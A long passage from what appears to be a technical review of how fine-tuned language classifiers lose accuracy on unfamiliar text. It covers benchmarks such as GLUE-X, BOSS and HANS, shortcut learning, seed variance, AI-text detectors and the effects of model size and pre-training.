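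The exam test therefore measures a mixture of grammar, vocabulary and coherence, while fine-tuning on CoLA teaches only grammar. The test is still informative, because the annotators scored 59.0 on it after seeing a few CoLA examples, while the models scored between 10.2 and 37.9. People evidently worked out much more of what the exam tested than the models did. But failing to work out what a test covers is different from losing accuracy on the same task, and the 15 percent figure is the better estimate of that loss.

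### Tests chosen to be hard

The losses in GLUE-X depend on which 15 test sets it uses. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers had been choosing test sets by popularity, and that many of those sets were too similar to the training data or too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, three of them text classification.

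They began each task with a large and varied training set. For sentiment, they used Amazon reviews from 29 product categories, labelled *positive*, *negative* or *neutral*. They then gathered candidate test sets and measured how similar each was to the training set by averaging the sentence vectors in each dataset and taking the cosine similarity of the two averages. They also fine-tuned a T5 model on the training set and tested it on every candidate. In choosing the final test sets, they kept at most one dataset per kind of source, avoided close matches and gave priority to the datasets on which accuracy fell most.

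| Test set | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon (out of 100) | Accuracy | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | Product reviews | 100 | 90.9% | As training source |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6% | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% | No |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9% | Yes |
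| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 57.3 | 47.4% | Yes |

BOSS's selection of three test sets from six candidates roughly doubles the apparent loss. The model averages 75.0 percent over all six, a gap of 15.9 points, and 57.5 percent over the three in BOSS, a gap of 33.5 points. Both averages are correct, but the second shows how a model does on shifts that researchers already know to be harmful. Part of the difference also arises because DSC and IMDb contain no neutral reviews, which makes those tests easier.

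Similarity of content again predicted the loss of accuracy poorly. DynaSent is more similar to the Amazon reviews than IMDb is, but accuracy on it was 45 points lower.

The model also lost a lot of accuracy on the other two classification tasks. On toxic comment detection, it scored 87.2 percent on the training source and between 57.5 and 68.8 percent on the three out-of-distribution sets. (A second table in the paper has slightly different figures.) On natural language inference, it fell from 89.4 percent on MNLI to 63.3 on WANLI, 37.1 on ContractNLI and 36.2 on ANLI. The last two scores are barely above the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing among three labels.

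Some of these tests were designed to be hard. People built ANLI by writing sentences until they found ones that a model got wrong. Yuan and colleagues built the hardest toxicity test by inserting typos and distracting sentences into comments from the training source. ContractNLI tests a more natural shift, to legal contracts, and the accuracy loss was nearly as large as on ANLI.

Choosing tests on which one model does badly could exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because other models may not share all of its failures. Results for T5-3B, a larger model that was not used to select the tests, suggest that the exaggeration is small. After fine-tuning on the same data, T5-3B averaged 58.7 percent on the three sentiment tests and 51.9 percent on the three inference tests, compared with 57.5 and 45.5 percent for the model used to select them.

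Yuan and colleagues also varied the model's size, the amount of training data, the number of training steps and the number of weights they adjusted. In sentiment analysis, OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy, but more slowly, so the gap widened as the classifier improved. For models trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, OOD accuracy first fell and then recovered as ID accuracy rose. They suggest that weaker classifiers learn to rely on words shared by the two sentences, and that stronger ones overcome this shortcut.

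### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

These older benchmarks mostly test models from 2018 to 2020 on datasets that are older still. More recent experiments find losses of similar size.

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on each of four sources in turn and tested them on all four. Each source supplied 10,000 training texts, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones, and the results are averages over eight training runs with different random seeds. The scores are F1, a measure that combines how many of the texts given a label deserve it with how many of the deserving texts get it. For RoBERTa they were:

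| Trained on | IMDb | Amazon | Hotel reviews | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.3 (ID) | 93.8 | 82.9 | 62.2 |
| Amazon | 90.9 | 95.4 (ID) | 90.5 | 71.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 74.9 | 87.3 | 96.7 (ID) | 70.9 |
| Twitter | 81.9 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 85.6 (ID) |

The classifier trained on IMDb film reviews scored slightly higher on Amazon reviews than on IMDb, but 31 points lower on tweets. About 8 of those points are lost because tweets are harder to classify, since even a classifier trained on them reaches an accuracy of only 85.6. The remaining 23 are the target drop, the accuracy lost by training on film reviews instead of tweets.

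The change in accuracy also depends on the direction of the shift. The classifier trained on tweets gained 2.5 points when tested on hotel reviews, while the one trained on hotel reviews lost almost 26 points when tested on tweets.

Each source is used equally often for training and testing, so differences in difficulty cancel out in the average. RoBERTa averaged 92.7 on its training sources and 82.0 on the others, a loss of nearly 11 points. BERT averaged 91.0 and 80.6. These losses are larger than GLUE-X found for sentiment, where all four test sets contained reviews. Most of the difference comes from the tweets.

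The loss is larger in hate-speech detection. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. In one set of results, fine-tuned BERT fell from 0.866 on its training source to an average of 0.688 on four other datasets, and RoBERTa fell from 0.873 to 0.709. BERT therefore lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Hate-speech datasets often define hate speech differently, so some of the loss probably reflects a change in the labelling rule, as with CoLA.

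Larger decoder models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OLMo2 with 32 billion parameters, almost 300 times as many as BERT-base, on examples from SNLI. It scored 98.0 percent on SNLI but averaged 70.2 percent on seven other inference datasets, where guessing would score 50 percent. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model dropped from 96.1 percent on SNLI to an average of 63.9 percent on the other datasets.

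The two models did poorly on different datasets. As the previous section showed, OPT failed on PAWS, which contains sentence pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, while OLMo2 scored 69.6. On SciTail, which comes from science questions, OPT scored 76.8 and OLMo2 only 60.7. Every model in the study did poorly on at least one dataset, but no dataset was difficult for all of them. Boglioni and colleagues used only 128 training examples, so these losses are not directly comparable with those of models fine-tuned on tens of thousands.

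### Detectors of AI-written text

Deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text is also text classification. Detectors constantly encounter new kinds of text, which may cover subjects missing from their training data or come from language models built after they were trained.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned ordinary RoBERTa classifiers on four detection benchmarks. The classifiers roughly matched or beat the benchmarks' own specialised detectors on in-distribution text, but often did much worse on out-of-distribution text.

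The FAID benchmark measures the effects of a new kind of writing and a new language model separately. Its training texts are student theses and abstracts of academic papers, labelled *human*, *machine* or *mixed*. RoBERTa-base correctly classified 93.7 percent of held-out texts and 92.7 percent of academic texts from language models it had not seen. On essays from the IELTS English exam, it scored 72.7 percent when they were written by people or familiar models, and 67.7 percent when they involved unfamiliar models. The new kind of writing lowered accuracy by 21 points, and new language models lowered it by one point on academic text and five on essays.

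When Shen and colleagues continued the fine-tuning on a separate set of essays, accuracy on the first set rose from 72.7 to 91.5 percent, so the essays were not especially hard to classify.

A second experiment used MAGE, a benchmark with ten kinds of text, including news, reviews and stories. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, repeating this with each kind held out in turn. Average AUROC was 0.934, not far below the 0.982 on in-distribution text for a detector trained on all ten.

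A university or publisher that uses a detector wants very few false accusations. Shen and colleagues therefore also measured what share of machine-written texts the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written ones. That share fell from 80.1 percent on in-distribution (ID) text to an average of 58.8 percent on ten unfamiliar kinds of text, and to 27.4 percent on one of them.

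Even this result depends on choosing a suitable threshold for the new texts, which takes labelled examples. Without an adjusted threshold, the detector did far worse, giving 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts (60.4 percent) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written.

A model can make such errors and still have a high AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose human-written texts from a new source get scores around 0.97 and machine-written ones around 0.999. The order is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every text as machine-written.

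The detector's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. More than 99 percent of its scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69 percent of those extreme predictions were correct. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that low confidence is an imperfect sign of unfamiliar text. They gave sentiment classifiers unrelated texts, such as newsgroup posts and image captions, and tried to detect them by the classifiers' low confidence. Catching 95 percent of these texts meant also flagging 33 percent of ordinary SST-2 sentences with BERT-base and 43 percent with RoBERTa.

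*Detecting the Machine* (2026) contains a similar case. RoBERTa, trained on the HC3 collection of human and ChatGPT answers, fell from 96.8 to 79.7 percent accuracy on answers from ELI5, a dataset named after a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.974. The average score for machine-written answers stayed close to 1, but the average for human-written answers rose from 0.06 to 0.41. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 90.4 to 84.0 percent. The loss is striking because one of HC3's five English parts comes from the same Reddit forum.

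*WaveDetect* (2026) reports that trained detectors such as RoBERTa do worse than guessing on unfamiliar topics, with an average AUROC of about 0.42 (guessing scores 0.5). The paper also introduces a competing detector, so its baseline deserves a close look. Shen and colleagues point out that several earlier papers of this kind compared their detectors with a 2019 classifier that had not been fine-tuned on the new data. But the RoBERTa model that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned could do almost as badly, with an AUROC of 0.533 when trained on machine-written peer reviews and tested on MAGE.

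In other tests, detectors did well on unfamiliar text. The detector that Shen and colleagues trained on MAGE had an average AUROC of 0.988 on HC3, slightly higher than on MAGE itself, and caught 89.6 percent of machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The machine-written texts in HC3 all come from early ChatGPT, which may make them easier to recognise. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports similar success for a detector built on DeBERTa, a later encoder model. With a threshold fixed in advance, it averaged 94.7 percent accuracy over the two labels on a large outside collection of scientific prose. Its errors were again mostly human-written texts flagged as machine-written. It flagged 10.6 percent of the human-written texts and missed 0.02 percent of the machine-written ones.

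## What makes the loss larger or smaller

A classifier often loses accuracy on text from a new source because it has learned a shortcut that works only on the training source. The training examples determine which shortcuts are available. How far the classifier relies on them also depends on its pre-training, its size, how researchers fine-tune it and, to a surprising degree, chance.

### How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

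The best-studied case comes from natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, discuss two sentence pairs:

- "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge".
- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge".

In both pairs, every word of the conclusion also appears in the opening sentence. A classifier that answers *entailment* (meaning "implies") whenever the words overlap this way labels the pair about the judge's payment correctly and the pair about the actor's payment incorrectly.

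On MNLI, the usual training set, the overlap rule is right 89 percent of the time when it applies. Among training pairs with full overlap, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 labeled *entailment* and 261 with another label.

Fine-tuning reduces the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x). The strength with which one example pushes up the score of its correct label is

1 − p(y|x)

An example whose correct label has a probability of 0.5 therefore pushes the weights ten times as hard as one at 0.95. At the start, nearly all examples push hard, and the weights that respond to an easy cue such as word overlap grow quickly. Soon the classifier assigns a high probability to the correct label for most entailed pairs with overlapping words. The pair about the judge's payment could also have trained the classifier to work out who paid whom, but it has little further effect on the weights once overlap alone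 has brought the probability of its correct label to 0.95.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this effect and proves that it occurs in a simplified network with two features. Strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The researchers found that penalising large output scores, which stopped the network from fitting examples so confidently from one feature, increased its response to the other. They also point out that starvation can be harmless or even useful if the test data contain the same dominant feature, because it keeps the network from overfitting to minor ones. Starvation therefore can't be detected from ID accuracy.

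Most of the remaining signal comes from the 261 contradicting pairs. Each one has a strong effect on training, but with 32 examples per batch, one appears only about every 47 batches. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the conclusion does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can fit those with another shortcut, by learning that a negation in only one of the two sentences means *contradiction*, without learning any syntax.

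LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a stronger result for a two-layer network. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, but the third number also matches the label in most examples. The third number is a shortcut because using it takes only one number instead of two. The network learns the shortcut exponentially fast, and its confident fit on most examples then slows further learning. They train the network on about as many examples as it would need to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples that fit the shortcut and zero on the rest.

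This proof requires λ to shrink as d grows, so that contradicting examples become extremely rare. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule too, but does not forget the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes the same order of learning in images of coloured digits, where the network learns colour early and the digit itself becomes dominant only later.

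### HANS

To test whether real classifiers use word overlap in this way, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule gives the right answer for only half of them. In some pairs, the conclusion rearranges words from the premise. In others, it is a continuous stretch of the premise, as with "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply "The actor danced". In a third group, the conclusion is a complete clause from the premise, such as "The artist slept" taken from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

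BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, labelled almost every HANS pair *entailment*. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on pairs where that label was correct, and mostly far below the 50 percent expected from guessing on pairs where it was wrong. It scored zero when the second sentence was the first with its subject and object swapped. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76 percent and linguists 97 percent. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on both labels, so they were evidently not using the overlap rule.

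The researchers mainly blamed the training data. Other tests had shown that BERT's vectors distinguish subjects from objects, but that distinction is rarely useful in MNLI. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS and kept its accuracy on MNLI (84.4 percent, against 84.1 before). Some of the improvement on HANS probably came from memorising templates. When the added pairs included passives that do not imply the conclusion but none that do, BERT scored zero on the missing kind.

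Newer experiments confirm the problem. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuned BERT averaged 9.5 percent accuracy on pairs with rearranged words where the overlap rule fails. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports results for decoder models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI and tested on all HANS pairs where the rule fails. A LLaMA model scored 39.2 percent and a Qwen model 45.1 percent, far better than BERT but still worse than guessing.

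### The few examples that contradict the shortcut

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the role of contradicting examples by deleting them. They count 727 pairs in MNLI with full overlap and no entailment, about 0.2 percent of the training set. (Counts differ between papers, presumably because researchers match words differently.)

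They sorted all non-entailed pairs by overlap and removed those with the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, while removing the same number of random examples did not lower it. By the time they had removed 6.4 percent of the training data, most pre-trained models did no better than a BERT model without pre-training, which scored 49.9 percent. Since 6.4 percent is about 25,000 pairs, examples with high but incomplete overlap seem to help too.

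Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps a model learn a pattern from a handful of examples, but does not enable it to handle a pattern missing from the fine-tuning data. The number of examples it needs depends on the pattern. The question-pair dataset QQP contains 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, yet pre-training hardly helped on PAWS, a test made of such pairs. BERT-base scored 36.1 percent and RoBERTa-base 42.6, compared with 40.6 for BERT without pre-training. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Even with about 12,000 PAWS training examples, the models struggled to reach 90 percent, whereas on HANS they quickly reached 100.

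Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT-base's PAWS score from 36.1 to 45.9 percent. Removing 228 contradicting pairs from QQP erased most of that gain, lowering the score to 38.2 percent, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3 percent. The benefit of extra data from other tasks therefore depended on a few examples in the original training set.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found a similar dependence in Llama-2-7B, a decoder model with about 60 times as many weights as BERT-base. They continued its fine-tuning on machine-written examples in which every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS pairs with rearranged words where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Unfiltered machine-written examples did not consistently strengthen the shortcut,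 although the researchers had expected them to.

### Differences between runs of the same model

Because so few training examples contradict the shortcut, small random differences in training can change the outcome. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. All runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples.

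| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | below 0.5 |
| HANS, overlap rule wrong: rearranged words | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| HANS, overlap rule wrong: continuous stretch | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| HANS, overlap rule wrong: complete clause | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

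MNLI scores don't distinguish the good runs from the bad ones. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93 percent of the MNLI examples. McCoy and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can end in many different solutions that fit the training data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this from the same 100 models. The models that do well on rearranged words and those that fail lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

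Variation between seeds makes models hard to compare. BERT scored zero on swapped subjects and objects in the original HANS paper, but that is the bottom of the range, and a different seed could have produced 66 percent. With a standard deviation of 12 points, two runs of the same model differ by roughly 14 points on average. A researcher who runs each of two models once on such a test can't tell a real difference of 10 points from luck. Even with five runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 7.6 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take 72 runs of each model.

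Results on most tests vary less from run to run. Over the whole of HANS, Tu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.4 points for BERT-base and 0.9 for RoBERTa-base across five seeds. Larger models can be less stable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on the paraphrase task MRPC. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Most of the spread for BERT-base came from the limited size of the test set, and its standard deviation on unlimited data would have been only about 0.21 points. BERT-large's would still have been 2.08, so some of its runs really were much worse than others.

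Recent work also finds that accuracy varies with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 (a standard deviation of 4.3 points) over five seeds on RTE, using in-distribution text. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing only the seed affected its accuracy more than any change they tried to the data or training recipe.

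GLUE-X reports one score per model and task, with no spread over seeds. Its OOD test for RTE includes HANS, so those scores are probably among the noisiest. Averaging over eight tasks reduces the noise, but a difference of less than a point between two models' averages is best treated as a tie.

### Pre-training data

RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text than BERT, and on more varied text, including news, web pages and stories. It usually does better than BERT on unfamiliar text. On HANS, Tu and colleagues report accuracy of 74.1 percent for RoBERTa-base and 62.5 percent for BERT-base, and 77.1 percent for RoBERTa-large and 71.4 percent for BERT-large. In GLUE-X, RoBERTa's relative decay is 2.5 percentage points lower than BERT's at both sizes.

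Hendrycks and colleagues found the largest differences on sentence similarity, where BERT-large lost an average of 11.0 points and RoBERTa-large 5.8 across four shifts between kinds of news and captions. They attribute RoBERTa's advantage to larger and more varied pre-training data. They also point out that quantity alone can't explain why pre-training helps, because GloVe's word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. Comparing RoBERTa with BERT can't separate the effects of data quantity, data variety, and RoBERTa's longer training and modified objective.

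Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, prove that if small changes to the input barely affect a model's loss, its loss on nearby distributions is also limited. Filling in masked words may encourage this stability, because the model has to work from damaged text. To test this, they slightly altered the word vectors going into each network. RoBERTa's final vectors moved less than BERT's, and BERT's moved less than those of a network with random weights. The theory covers only small shifts, because the limit becomes too loose to be useful for distributions far from the training data.

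Newer results suggest that RoBERTa's advantage over BERT comes more from higher accuracy overall than from a smaller loss on unfamiliar text. In the 2026 sentiment experiments by Harkare and colleagues, RoBERTa beat BERT by 1.7 points on the training sources and by 1.4 points on unfamiliar sources, so its loss was no smaller than BERT's.

### Model size and distillation

Larger models do better on unfamiliar text, but whether they lose less depends on how one measures it. Hendrycks and colleagues found no reduction in the gap from using larger versions of BERT or ALBERT. On the four sentence-similarity shifts, BERT-large actually lost more than BERT-base (11.0 points against 8.0). The GLUE-X results look more favourable:

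| Models | OOD average | Gap in points | Relative decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base → large | 64.1 → 65.8 | 18.0 → 17.5 | 21.9% → 21.0% |
| RoBERTa, base → large | 68.7 → 71.6 | 16.5 → 16.2 | 19.4% → 18.5% |
| XLNet, base → large | 64.6 → 69.7 | 17.7 → 17.1 | 21.5% → 19.7% |
| BART, base → large | 65.9 → 70.4 | 17.2 → 16.7 | 20.7% → 19.2% |
| T5, base → large | 70.1 → 72.8 | 15.9 → 14.9 | 18.5% → 17.0% |
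| ELECTRA, base → large | 67.8 → 74.6 | 18.1 → 14.6 | 21.1% → 16.3% |
| GPT-2, smallest → medium | 61.2 → 65.0 | 18.1 → 16.8 | 22.9% → 20.5% |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. For BERT, the larger version narrows the GLUE-X gap by only half a point, which is almost no effect. Relative decay falls further because the in-distribution score in its denominator rises. Most of the other changes are also small enough that each could be noise on its own, but all seven go in the same direction. If size made no difference, that would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

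The benefit of larger size is also inconsistent. ELECTRA-small, with 13 million weights, has a lower relative decay than ELECTRA-base, and GPT-2-large hardly improves on GPT-2-medium. T5-small, with 61 million weights, has a relative decay of 18.6 percent, lower than that of BERT-large, which has 335 million. Yang and colleagues conclude that the type of model may matter more than its size.

Model size seems to help more against a known shortcut. Tu and colleagues found that BERT-large beat BERT-base by almost 9 points on HANS, and that RoBERTa-large was slightly less sensitive than the other models to removing examples that contradict the shortcut from the training data.

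Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, a version of BERT made this way, has about 40 percent fewer weights than BERT-base. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that distillation can reduce robustness. In their inference experiment, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points when moved from telephone conversations to letters, while BERT-base gained 0.9. But on restaurant reviews, DistilBERT gained 0.6 points on average when moved to a different cuisine, while BERT-base lost 0.8.

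In GLUE-X, DistilBERT's OOD average is 2.2 points below BERT-base's, but its drop from in-distribution to OOD accuracy is only 0.3 points larger. Distillation therefore lowers accuracy on both familiar and new sources, with at most a small extra loss on the new ones. ALBERT-base has under 12 million weights because its layers share them, yet its OOD average of 65.3 is higher than BERT-base's, so having few weights does not by itself lower OOD accuracy.

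### Tuning method

The length of fine-tuning makes a large difference to accuracy on HANS. Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levels off after about three epochs (passes through the training data), while its accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth. The training loss on examples that contradict the shortcut takes more than 15 epochs to approach zero. This would be expected if the model learns the shortcut first and a few rare examples gradually correct it. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning BERT-base for more than ten epochs significantly improves its HANS score.

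A researcher who stops training when in-distribution accuracy levels off misses later gains in accuracy on HANS. The 100 BERT runs all stopped after three epochs, so longer training might have raised their scores. But longer training can also do harm if the model memorises wrong labels, as in the image experiment by Sanyal and colleagues.

Another choice is which weights to adjust. Linear probing trains only the classification head and leaves the pre-trained weights alone. Earlier work in image classification found that it can beat full fine-tuning under large shifts, because full fine-tuning may distort useful pre-trained features. When Yang and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on MNLI, linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on both ID and OOD text. Training the head first and then all the weights did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. This order is meant to protect the pre-trained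 weights from the misleading updates that a random head causes early in training. These results are only suggestive because they come from one model and one task.

Yi and colleagues instead changed the training examples through adversarial training. An algorithm searches for the small change to a text's word vectors that most increases the training loss, and the model trains on the altered version. With one version of this method, BERT-base's drop in accuracy when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb shrank from 3.5 to 2.1 points, and its drop in the opposite direction shrank from 7.4 to 6.4. The results on sentence similarity were mixed.

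Some methods, such as product-of-experts training, target the shortcut directly. The classifier trains alongside a second model that relies on the shortcut, and examples that the second model already classifies correctly contribute less to the classifier's training. In *UNMASK*, this raised BERT's overall HANS score from 52.4 to 63.8 percent. On the pairs with rearranged words where the overlap rule fails, accuracy rose from 9.5 to 54.3 percent, but with a standard deviation of 19 points over three seeds. Tu and colleagues had reached 62.5 percent overall with ordinary fine-tuning for up to 20 epochs, so a new method needs to beat a baseline that was trained for long enough.

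## Does the type of pre-training matter?

Yang and colleagues report "no significant difference in the OOD robustness between generative and discriminative models" on GLUE-X. Their finding concerns pre-training and architecture rather than how a model picks a label.

The GLUE-X scores only weakly support the finding. The two groups have similar averages, but both groups are small and mixed. The T5 family loses less than its in-distribution (ID) scores would predict, possibly because its pre-training included labelled examples from some of the test sets. Other researchers have since trained encoders and decoders on identical data, a much fairer comparison, but their published results do not cover classification of out-of-distribution (OOD) text.

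### How GLUE-X groups its models

Yang and colleagues call six models discriminative (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each in two sizes) and eight generative (two sizes of BART, three of T5 and three of GPT-2). They list ELECTRA as both and put ALBERT and DistilBERT in a separate group of efficient models. They report no significance test and no repeated runs, so they seem to use "significant" in its everyday sense.

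The first row below gives each group's mean relative decay, calculated from the published scores. The other rows show how the means change when models are moved between groups or excluded.

| Grouping | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| As in GLUE-X | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| ELECTRA added to the discriminative group | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| XLNet moved to the generative group | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| T5 left out | 20.3% | 20.7% |
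| XLNet moved and T5 left out | 20.2% | 20.7% |

XLNet could be grouped with GPT-2 because both predict tokens one after another, although XLNet does so in a shuffled order. Moving it halves the difference between the groups, from 0.6 to 0.3 percentage points. Leaving out T5 reverses the difference.

These differences are all small compared with the spread within each group. The discriminative models range from 18.5 to 21.9 percent and the generative ones from 17.0 to 22.9 percent. BERT and RoBERTa, which share an architecture and a fill-in-the-blank task, are 2.5 points apart at both sizes, about four times the difference between the group averages.

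A rough t-test on the 14 decay figures gives t = 0.7, far below the significance threshold of about 2.2. With so few models and so much spread, the group averages would have to differ by about 1.8 points to reach significance. The required difference is actually larger, because models from the same family resemble each other, which leaves fewer than 14 independent data points. GLUE-X therefore rules out a large difference between the groups, but a one-point difference could easily go undetected.

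### Models with the same ID score

The groups also differ in how good their models are, which affects relative decay. Comparing models with nearly equal ID scores avoids this problem:

| Model | GLUE-X group | ID average | OOD average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Discriminative | 83.26 | 65.80 | 17.5 |
| GPT-2-large | Generative | 83.57 | 66.46 | 17.1 |
| BART-base | Generative | 83.04 | 65.89 | 17.2 |
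| RoBERTa-large | Discriminative | 87.83 | 71.62 | 16.2 |
| T5-large | Generative | 87.70 | 72.81 | 14.9 |
| DistilBERT | Cheap models | 80.21 | 61.94 | 18.3 |
| T5-small | Generative | 80.35 | 65.43 | 14.9 |

BERT-large (an encoder), GPT-2-large (a decoder) and BART-base (an encoder-decoder) were each pre-trained on a different task. Their OOD averages are within 0.7 points of each other. This gap is about as large as the one between their ID averages, and too small to distinguish from random variation between fine-tuning runs.

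T5 is the exception. T5-small matches DistilBERT on ID text and beats it by 3.5 points on OOD text.

Fitting a straight line to all 19 models leads to the same conclusion. OOD averages rise by about 1.2 points for each extra ID point, and the line explains 93 percent of the variation. The BART, GPT-2 and RoBERTa models all lie within half a point of the line, while BERT and XLNet lie between half a point and one point below it. T5-small is 2.6 points above the line, T5-large 1.2 and T5-base about half a point. T5 therefore has some effective robustness, while the other generative families have none.

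Yang and colleagues also found that ID and OOD scores follow a straight line more closely for discriminative models than for generative ones. This difference also seems to come from T5. Across the task averages, the correlation is 0.995 for the six discriminative models and 0.960 for the eight generative ones, but the generative correlation rises to 0.995 without T5.

### T5's labelled training data

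T5 was pre-trained on labelled tasks as well as unlabelled text, whereas BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 learned only from unlabelled text before fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face, which hosts the released models, the labelled tasks for T5-small include the GLUE tasks CoLA, SST-2, MRPC, STS-B and QQP.

This matters most for the two paraphrase tasks, because GLUE-X uses each as an OOD test for the other. When T5 is fine-tuned on MRPC and tested on QQP, it has already been trained on labeled question pairs from the same source as the test data.

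T5 had probably trained on many of the exact test pairs. GLUE-X uses 404,276 pairs from QQP, which equals the combined size of GLUE's training and validation sets for that task. The training set makes up about 90 percent of that total, so if T5's developers used all of it, T5 had already trained on about nine in ten of these test pairs, with the correct answers.

The scores on MRPC's OOD tests fit this explanation:

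| Model | MRPC, ID score | MRPC, OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 89.13 | 71.63 |
| T5-base | 91.22 | 70.90 |
| T5-large | 92.01 | 72.66 |
| BART-large | 92.21 | 70.56 |
| ELECTRA-large | 92.60 | 69.96 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.36 | 65.19 |
| BERT-large | 90.26 | 62.06 |
| GPT-2-large | 87.78 | 62.05 |

T5-small, with 61 million weights, beats RoBERTa-large by 6.4 points on the OOD tests despite scoring 3.2 points lower on MRPC. T5's data mix could explain why the smallest model stands out most. When setting the proportions, T5's developers counted the unlabelled text as at most 710,000 examples for the small model and 8.66 million for the large one, so labelled tasks made up a much larger share of T5-small's training than of T5-large's.

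Two other results fit this explanation less well. BART-large nearly matches T5, though its pre-training included no labelled tasks. T5 also has no advantage in the opposite direction, when models are fine-tuned on QQP and tested on pairs from MRPC and Twitter. T5-small scores 67.2 against BERT-base's 67.5, and T5-large scores 72.3 against RoBERTa-large's 76.1. But MRPC has only a few thousand labelled pairs, a tiny part of T5's training mixture, so T5 would have learned much less from it than from QQP.

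Another check is to leave out the tasks that could distort the comparison. Besides the paraphrase tasks, CoLA is a candidate because of its unusual scale. T5-small scores only 43.9 on CoLA's ID test, against 59.8 for BERT-base, so it has less to lose. These are the average decays for each family over all eight tasks, and over the five that remain without CoLA, MRPC and QQP:

| Family | All eight tasks | Five tasks |
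|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| RoBERTa | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| XLNet | 20.6% | 10.9% |
| BART | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| T5 | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-2 | 21.3% | 12.2% |
| ELECTRA | 19.2% | 9.8% |

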